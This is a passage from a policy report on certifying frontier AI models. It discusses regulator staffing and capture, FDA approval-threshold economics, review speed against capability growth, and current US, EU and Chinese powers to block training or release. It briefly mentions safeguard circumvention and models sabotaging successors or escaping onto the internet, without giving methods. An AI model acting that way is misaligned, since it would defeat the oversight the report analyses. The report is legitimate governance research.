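Borrowed staff are therefore attractive, because a developer's engineer who spent two years at the agency would bring recent knowledge that a career official wouldn't have. Khan considers a revolving door close to unavoidable and calls for recusal rules, barriers against conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. Recusal would stop the engineer from judging a former employer, but with only about five developers, the engineer's next employer may well be one of the companies under review. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can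 work for a bank they recently supervised. A year is a long time to be away from frontier AI, so an agency with a similar rule might have to pay people during that year or lose applicants.

Owning shares in AI companies also creates a conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was heading for $900 billion. Governments should require such sales, but they should expect some excellent candidates to turn down the job as a result.

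Industry fees could pay for most of this. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and these now cover nearly half of the agency's budget. If five developers split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million, or 1.7% of a $1 billion research budget. Compulsory fees are less likely to bias an agency if the law sets them and the agency receives them whatever it decides. Private auditors face a worse incentive when a client can replace them. IFP also supports a foundation that would let companies and philanthropies fund projects at CAISI's parent institute. Donations would be more flexible than fees, but a donor can stop giving after an unwelcome finding.

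Government examiners could also work inside each developer, as they do at the largest banks. Unlike METR or Apollo, they could have a legal right to documents and staff. They would also need safeguards against capture, which has been a problem in bank supervision. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed so many problems before the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up, and one person told him that capture set in within three weeks. Examiners who rotate between companies and report to colleagues outside would be less likely to adopt a company's point of view, though they would lose some knowledge of how each company works when they move.

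Khan adds that the government might not need a large industry of private auditors. Accrediting outside assessors makes sense when there are too many companies for officials to examine, but officials could examine about five developers themselves. Direct examination would also keep the work close to classified information. However, a small agency could become unable to keep up with the number of models and internal uses, so some mix of government examiners and private auditors may be necessary.

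### Using AI to judge safety research

AI already does much of the work of building and running tests, so a short-staffed agency might hope to use it in place of the experts it can't hire. But a certifier also has to judge whether a safety argument is any good.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert reviewers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so it was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reported a rerun with newer models, in which two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

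The same model broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. The difference may be that the model gets constant feedback on whether an attack is working but none on a research proposal. Two other studies fit this explanation. *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight AI research tasks where it could learn from the results. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents each propose five small experiments based on a new paper and choose among them, and found no evidence that their choices were better than the first experiment they had written down.

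*TASTE* has limits as a guide to certification. The experts often disagreed, so their verdicts can't be treated as the truth, and choosing a promising research proposal is different from finding a flaw in a safety case. Models may also improve quickly, though the rerun showed no sign of this. For now, an agency could use AI to search a developer's records or rerun its tests, but it would have little reason to trust an AI's judgment of whether the evidence was adequate. It would also have to rent the best models from the developers it was judging.

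### The state as customer and military user

Even a well-staffed agency independent of the industry would belong to a government with its own interests. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that can shut a company out of defence work.

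The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic fought the designations in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

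The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a safety regulator would usually want a developer to have that ability, because someone has to restrict, retrain or shut off a model that turns out to be misaligned. A general who relies on the same model in a war has good reason to fear that its maker could do so. A government that both certifies models and uses them in war would have to choose whether developers should keep this control, and the Pentagon has already shown that it would prefer they didn't.

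The Pentagon dispute also makes other decisions harder to trust. Sexton writes that the June export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. He asks whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, would have received the same treatment, or whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the order, but outsiders cannot rule that out because the government never explained why it lifted the restrictions or what had changed.

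A government could also be too lenient with a model it wants. An AI that can break into a hardened network for $168 would be valuable to an intelligence agency, and officials who fear falling behind China may be reluctant to delay it. UK AISI's close ties to Britain's security services improve its cyber tests, but they also mean some of its findings go to agencies that might use the capabilities it discovers.

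The United States faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics persuaded Congress that one body should not do both, and in 1974 it abolished the commission and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CAISI is moving the other way. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials will answer to the White House's science and cyber directors. A White House official cited problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department, and supporters think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The move would also put the people who judge models closer to those responsible for keeping America ahead.

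The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* warns of political control from the other side, since a future administration might impose its own ideological aims on such bodies. Both parties therefore have some reason to want a more independent agency. Congress could give the agency's head a fixed term and move the agency out of a department whose job is to promote American business. Congress would also have to decide whether the agency could refuse a model that the military wanted to use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no such power over the Navy, which runs its reactors without a commission licence.

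## Blame for wrongful approval, blame for wrongful delay, and the speed of review

Even an expert, independent certifier will never be certain that a frontier model is safe. It has to decide how much doubt to accept, and the right amount depends on how bad it would be to approve an unsafe model or delay a safe one.

### When approval is worth the risk

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that Calder's new model, C5, is unsafe. Approving an unsafe model would cause a loss *H*, holding back a safe one would cause a loss *D*, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected loss is then *pH* if the regulator approves C5 and (1 − *p*)*D* if it refuses. Approval is the better choice when

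*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which gives *p* < *D*/(*D* + *H*)

If wrongful approval would be 99 times as bad as wrongful delay, *H* is 99, *D* is 1 and the threshold is 1%. The regulator should approve C5 if the risk is 0.5% and refuse if it is 2%.

The people who decide rarely bear these losses in the same proportion as the public does. The table shows how much that can matter.

| Who decides | *H* as they feel it | *D* as they feel it | Approves if the risk is below |
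|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs the public's losses correctly | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| An official who gets ten times the blame for wrongful approvals | 990 | 1 | about 0.1% |
| A developer that bears a tenth of the harm and feels delay ten times as strongly | 9.9 | 10 | about 50% |

Even if the official, the developer and the public agreed completely about the evidence, they could reach different decisions. At a risk of 0.5%, the official would refuse a model that the public should want, while the developer would approve a model at almost any risk up to 50%.

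The developer's figures are invented, but they lean in a realistic direction. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage its model does. It also counts customers who leave for a rival during a delay as a loss, although they still get an AI model.

### Why the victims of delay are harder to see

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Her caution became famous because the harm in Europe showed what approval would have done, and hardly anyone would have remembered the delay if the drug had been harmless.

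While a good drug is under review, patients die of the disease it treats, and their families may never learn that the drug existed. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) places these patients in an "invisible graveyard". But when a bad drug kills people, journalists can name some of the victims and the agency that approved the drug.

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains why the FDA takes wrongful approval so seriously. Much of the agency's power comes from the trust of doctors, companies and Congress, and withdrawing a drug means publicly admitting a mistake. If the agency has waited too long, it can approve the drug without such an admission.

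The victims of delay are sometimes visible, though. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. These patients knew they were ill and which drugs they wanted, and they were very well organised. The agency had already been preparing rules to get drugs for life-threatening diseases to patients faster, and it issued them that month.

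### What the 1962 drug law cost

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to count the invisible losses by comparing drug introductions before and after 1962, when Congress began requiring proof that drugs work. According to his figures, as Stanford University reproduces them, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Introductions of other new drugs, such as new combinations of old ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94.

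A law that removed only useless drugs could also cause a fall like this. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, Peltzman found that ineffective drugs were no less common after the law than before. He also concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and cost consumers $50 million a year by reducing competition. He put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

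McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) criticized Peltzman's work in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. One weakness is that Peltzman judged whether drugs worked partly by their sales, on the theory that people stop buying drugs that don't work. But doctors often can't tell from their own patients whether a drug works, which is why Congress wanted trials. Other things also changed besides the law. Drug research became less productive in Britain over the same years, though by less than in the United States, and thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more careful even without a new law.

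Peltzman's method was also bound to undervalue protection against rare disasters. If a stricter law prevents one disaster like thalidomide every 30 years, eight years of data will probably include the law's harms but not its main benefit. His work gives good reason to think that the law slowed the arrival of new drugs, but it is much less certain how large the net loss was, or even whether there was one.

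Sometimes the harm from delay is obvious. In December 2020, when the FDA authorised the first covid vaccines, the disease was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. *Peltzman Revisited*, which returns to Peltzman's question with recent evidence, concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines that year had unprecedented net benefits. Because *D* was so high, a sensible regulator would have accepted more uncertainty than for a new hay fever tablet.

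### A different threshold for each disease

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how much the acceptable uncertainty should vary with the deadliness of the disease. Drug trials normally use the same standards however deadly the disease is. They allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass by luck, and they are usually large enough to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing.

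The two economists replaced these fixed figures with a calculation of expected harm. They used data on 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States to estimate what patients lose when a useless drug with side effects passes and when a good one fails. They also counted the patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. For each disease, they chose the trial size and pass mark that minimized the expected harm.

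| Disease | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |
| Usual standard for all diseases | 2.5% |

By this analysis, the FDA's usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is a later version of the analysis, published in an economics journal. The results depend on how one values a side effect against an early death, but anyone using the method at least has to state those values.

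These percentages differ from *p*, the chance that the particular drug under review is bad. If half the drugs in trials work and 80% of those pass, a 2.5% error rate means that about 3% of approved drugs are useless. An error rate of 27.9% would raise that share to about 26%. A dying patient with no alternative might reasonably accept that risk.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also point out that the calculation can be reversed to infer from a regulator's approval threshold how heavily it weighs each error. An AI certifier that refuses anything with a risk above 5% treats wrongful approval as 19 times as bad as wrongful delay, and one with a limit of 0.1% treats it as 999 times as bad. A legislature could set this ratio itself and ask the certifier only to estimate the risk, *p*, which would leave less room for an official's fear of blame to influence the decision.

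But the official's estimates would be hard to check afterwards. If each of 20 approvals carries a 1% risk, there is an 82% chance that nothing goes wrong. If each carries a 3% risk, the chance is still 54%. Several years without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the official had been careful rather than lucky.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Legislators can make delay more visible by setting a deadline. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency had to finish 90% of reviews within 12 months (later 10) for most drugs and six months for urgent ones, or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

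The deadlines also changed the timing of the agency's approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had dropped about twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such rush of approvals in the sixth month.

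Whether the rush made drugs less safe is more controversial. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that 14% of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of others. They counted withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the FDA's most serious kind. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but said the agency's records had mistakes too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* puts his corrected figures at 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

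That amounts to about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few warnings can change the comparison a lot. The correction lowered the ratio between the groups from nearly five to three. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's corrected data put only 28% of drugs in that period, which suggests that the two sides also disagreed about how to count.

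The 2012 study still found that drugs approved just before the deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis had clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Nardinelli was an FDA economist with his agency's reputation at stake, and Carpenter was defending his own earlier finding. A fair reading is that the deadlines clearly caused a rush, but it is not settled whether the rush caused harm.

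Even if it did, the deadlines may have been worth it. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years.

### How the calculation changes for AI

Frontier AI could cause harm on a scale that no drug can. Suppose a delay would cause a million deaths because new medicines arrive later, while a wrongful approval could kill everyone, about 8 billion people. The threshold is then about 0.0125%. No current method can show that the risk from a highly capable model is that low. Even the 2% in the earlier example, which generously assumed that four lines of evidence were fully independent, is 160 times that threshold. Someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is a few million deaths would get a far higher threshold. Much of the disagreement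 over certification is therefore about *H*.

Irreversible harm also strengthens the case for waiting when the risk is below the threshold. With *H* = 99 and *D* = 1 as before, if C5 has a 0.5% risk of being unsafe, approving it now has an expected loss of about 0.50. If one more month of tests would reduce benefits by 0.1 and catch half of all unsafe models without any false alarms, the expected loss would be about 0.35. The regulator should therefore wait, even though approving C5 now would be better than refusing it outright.

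Competition from rivals, by contrast, can raise the threshold for acceptable risk. If 90% of the harm from C5 would happen anyway because another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, approving C5 adds harm of only 9.9 instead of 99, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. Anthropic's marginal risk analysis uses similar reasoning. But if five developers each had their own certifier and all five certifiers accepted a 9% risk, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one model was unsafe, assuming the risks were independent. A single certifier for all five should not apply this argument to any rival it can also stop, though it would still have to consider developers it cannot stop.

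Harm from AI may also be harder to trace to an approval than harm from a drug, because people harmed by a drug have taken it. If C4 leaves a subtle flaw in C5, and C5 passes it on to C6, investigators may never connect the resulting damage to the official who approved C4. But Calder will know how many days the official made it wait and can tell reporters what the wait cost. An AI certifier might therefore get more blame for delay than for approval, the opposite of the FDA's position. A disaster with an obvious cause could reverse this within days, and the agency might then refuse nearly everything.

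### How much AI changes during a review

Researchers at METR often measure AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the frontier horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a review of *t* months.

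| Length of review | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's trial wait before some internal research use | 9% |
| 30 days | The longest early access the US government seeks before release | 21% |
| 90 days | The longer of Amodei's proposed waits | 77% |
| 6 months | FDA deadline for urgent drugs | 3.2 times |
| 10 months | FDA deadline for most other drugs | 6.9 times |

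If Calder submitted a model with a 27-hour horizon, about the best that public models now reach, the frontier would reach about 185 hours, more than four working weeks, by the end of a ten-month review. Calder would probably have abandoned the model by then. After a 30-day review, the model would be somewhat behind its rivals but still useful.

The growth rate is fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would put growth over ten months between 5.8 and 8.5 times. The time horizons themselves are much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

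It is less clear what the growth means, since a sevenfold increase in time horizon does not make a model seven times as useful or as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

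Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark tasks are far tidier than real work. He found that extrapolations from METR's data overstate the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI by a factor of about 33. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations implied. If he is right, customers lose less from a delay than the table suggests, because they need AI that works reliably. His findings are less reassuring about safety, because an attacker who can try a thousand times may need to succeed only once.

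The table also assumes that other developers keep their current pace. If the same review applied to every leading developer, the frontier would advance more slowly, and Calder would lose much less by waiting.

### Deadlines, provisional approval and silence

A review of frontier AI needs a deadline, because an official who fears blame can otherwise keep asking for more tests. Carpenter and colleagues show how to improve on the FDA's deadlines. Once the agency missed the deadline for a drug, that drug no longer counted towards the agency's target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry. A penalty that grows with each extra week would preserve the incentive to finish. The certifier should also be able to take one extension if it publishes its reasons, and the review period should start only when the developer has handed over all the records.

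Provisional approval is another way to shorten the wait. The regulator could let Calder use C5 for a few months under close monitoring and decide on full approval later. Drug regulation gives some reason to doubt this approach, since companies often fail to finish the studies they promise. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to demand such studies and change safety labels. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, a review of 560 drugs found that the time from approval to the first safety action did not change significantly, although some actions came earlier.

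An expiry date would help more than a promise. If C5's approval ended automatically after 90 days, Calder would have to produce the missing evidence to keep using C5, and the regulator would not have to prove that anything was wrong. But expiry works only for uses that someone can undo, so it would not work for letting C5 write the code that trains C6.

The law also has to specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If models are then approved by default, every model the certifier has no time to examine will be approved. Under the threshold formula, this is acceptable only if the proportion of those models that are unsafe is below *D*/(*D* + *H*). Default approval also gives developers a reason to submit more documents than the certifier can review. Kelsey worked under such a rule, the 60-day limit in the 1938 drug law. She delayed thalidomide by repeatedly finding the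 application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass, and the drug would have been approved.

If a certifier's silence counts as refusal, the certifier can block a model without explaining why, and a government can block one by understaffing the certifier. The United States has tried counting silence as approval and as refusal for new industrial chemicals. From 1976 a company could generally start making a new chemical after 90 days unless the Environmental Protection Agency acted. Since 2016 the agency has had to decide on each chemical before production can start. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the agency had typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time. The change stopped chemicals from going into production without proper examination,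 but it created a long queue.

A queue is still the better problem when a mistake would be irreversible, since a certifier can shorten it by hiring people. The default when the regulator doesn't respond in time could therefore depend on how the model would be used. If the regulator said nothing about C5 within 30 days, Calder might be free to let C5 answer customers' questions under existing monitoring, but not to let it work on C6. Calder would also need a way to force a decision. US courts can already order a federal agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than the useful life of a model. An AI law would have to give the court its own deadline, measured in days.

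## Who can legally block a training run or a release today

Most of the certifiers described above would need a new law before they could block a training run or a release. Under the laws in force in December 2026, US, EU and Chinese officials can keep a model off a market or limit who uses it, but none clearly has the power to stop a company from training a model or using one internally over doubts about its alignment. A judge might have that power, and several plaintiffs have asked one to use it.

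### The voluntary access period

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the order bars reading its provisions on this process as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

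The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or set a date for wider release, so a developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

The scheme's benchmark measures how well a model can attack computers, so a badly misaligned model that is poor at hacking would not qualify for review. The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outsider can catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments.

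The order is public, but the framework setting out the detailed terms on which developers take part is not. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release it.

### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

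Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger tool. US export rules let the Commerce Department notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

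The letter Anthropic received on June 12 was far broader. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26 Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A letter of June 30 lifted the controls on both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and access returned the next day. The head of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

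Whether the letter was lawful depends largely on whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Users receive the model's answers but never see its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a "release" of technology would be a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department advised in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill now in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power now.

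The government's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. If that works, access does give away some of the technology. But existing rules don't treat showing a foreigner compiled software inside the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for denying access to Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the question.

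The episode shows that an export order of doubtful legality can still take a model off the market for 18 days, because a company that ignores it risks criminal penalties. Such an order would be much less useful against a training run. Calder could train C5 in an American data centre, let only American staff use it, and have C5 write the code for C6 without exporting anything. But the leading developers employ many foreign researchers, and the June letter covered those at Anthropic until Commerce exempted them for Mythos 5. Commerce could therefore disrupt a developer's internal work, but only indirectly, through a law about foreign access.

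### Why Conner calls this de facto licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in a Lawfare article (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) sets out his argument. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

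No statute required OpenAI to ask or to wait. But the company had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models, and Conner thinks every developer now faces that threat. The administration sets the standard, has a say in who gets early access and influences the release date, which are the main things a licensing agency does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June, calling the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases, although two other people said it was now deciding who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

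Conner's description fits what happened in June and July, but those events involved only two developers, and OpenAI may have had motives other than fear. Just Security's essay on the order argues that large companies can gain from such a partnership because it lends them the state's authority and makes it harder for smaller companies to compete. The scheme also compares poorly with licensing in one respect, because a developer dealing with the White House, unlike a drug company, has no public test to meet and no settled way to appeal. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

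### What emergency and defence powers allow

Just Security notes that Trump would have needed authority from a statute to make the access period compulsory, either an existing one, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one. The leading precedent is from 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

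The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is one of two existing statutes that might provide this authority. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the government has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress exempted "informational materials", a term that could plausibly cover a model's answers, according to the Harvard essay. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, so judges may be unwilling to find other large powers in it. And an American company that trains a model in the United States for its own use may not be dealing with any foreigner, which would put it outside the act.

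The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies more directly to domestic industry. Congress wrote it to secure production rather than prevent it, and it lets a president put defence orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might try to use it to redirect a data centre from a training run to military work. That would delay the run, but the government would have to show that it needed the computers for national defence, and the developer could resume the run elsewhere.

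The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an order under the act requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the federal government gave up its main legal tool for learning about a large training run before it finished.

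The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has a narrower power. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models that the company had built from users' pictures after misleading them. The commission acted after the harm, and its case was about the data. It would be much less likely to have grounds to act against a company that trained a dangerous model without deceiving anyone.

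### California, New York and Illinois

States have passed the only American laws written specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. The largest developers must follow a published safety framework and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must normally tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

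California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty is unusual because most laws apply only after a model is released. But the office can't block a training run or release based on what it reads. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for each violation, and a company can comply fully while training a model that the office considers reckless.

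The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and removed the ban. From January 2027 developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois took a similar approach in SB 315, which Ziosi counts among the laws that SB 53 inspired. Under these laws officials can learn that something has gone wrong, but developers do not need their approval before a training run or a release.

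The Trump administration has nevertheless tried to curb state regulation. In December 2025 the president signed an order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funds, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) describes. The order also called for a national law that would override state AI laws. MBHB's *The Viability of Trump's AI Executive Order* explains that the order can't override them because it isn't federal law. Congress has been reluctant to pass a law that would. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Democrats, who want more regulation, won back Congress in November 2026.

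Preemption could have its largest effect on the power of state attorneys general to sue under laws against deception and public nuisance that aren't specific to AI. A judge who agrees with such a suit can order a company to stop. A preemption law broad enough to cover these suits would remove the only way a state might halt a training run.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit power now in force to stop a frontier model. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall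 a model "where necessary and appropriate". If the developer refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

"Necessary and appropriate" gives the Commission almost as much discretion as "adequate" would. The Commission doesn't have to prove imminent danger, whereas the government would under Anthropic's leaked draft bill. But a developer needs no permission before it releases a model, so it is up to the Commission to act. The only known use of these new powers so far is the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

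The EU AI Act barely applies to training, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the act's threshold of 10^25 operations, so officials may hear about a training run while it is still going on, but they have no express power to halt it. The act's preamble also exempts some purely internal uses of a model that the company doesn't sell in Europe.

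The Commission has some indirect influence, because a company that wants to sell C5 in the EU has reason to listen if officials raise doubts about how it is training the model. But the company could skip Europe, or release C5 there a year late, and use it for research in California in the meantime. The AI Act would then protect Europeans from some uses of C5, but not from a dangerous successor that escaped onto the internet.

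### China's filing rules

China requires more before release than either the United States or the EU. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although the filing is formally only a registration, in practice officials test the service and the company waits for them to accept the filing before launching, so the system works much like a licence. Hundreds of services have completed the process.

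The regulator's adequacy standard is fairly exact. Under guidance from 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must decline at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. This standard depends less on the assessor's judgment than any Western law does. However, the risks are mainly about content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass every question and still sabotage its successor.

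The rules do not apply to a company that develops and uses a model without offering a service to the public in mainland China. They therefore cannot be used to block training or internal deployment either, although the Chinese state has other ways to influence companies.

### California's suit against OpenAI

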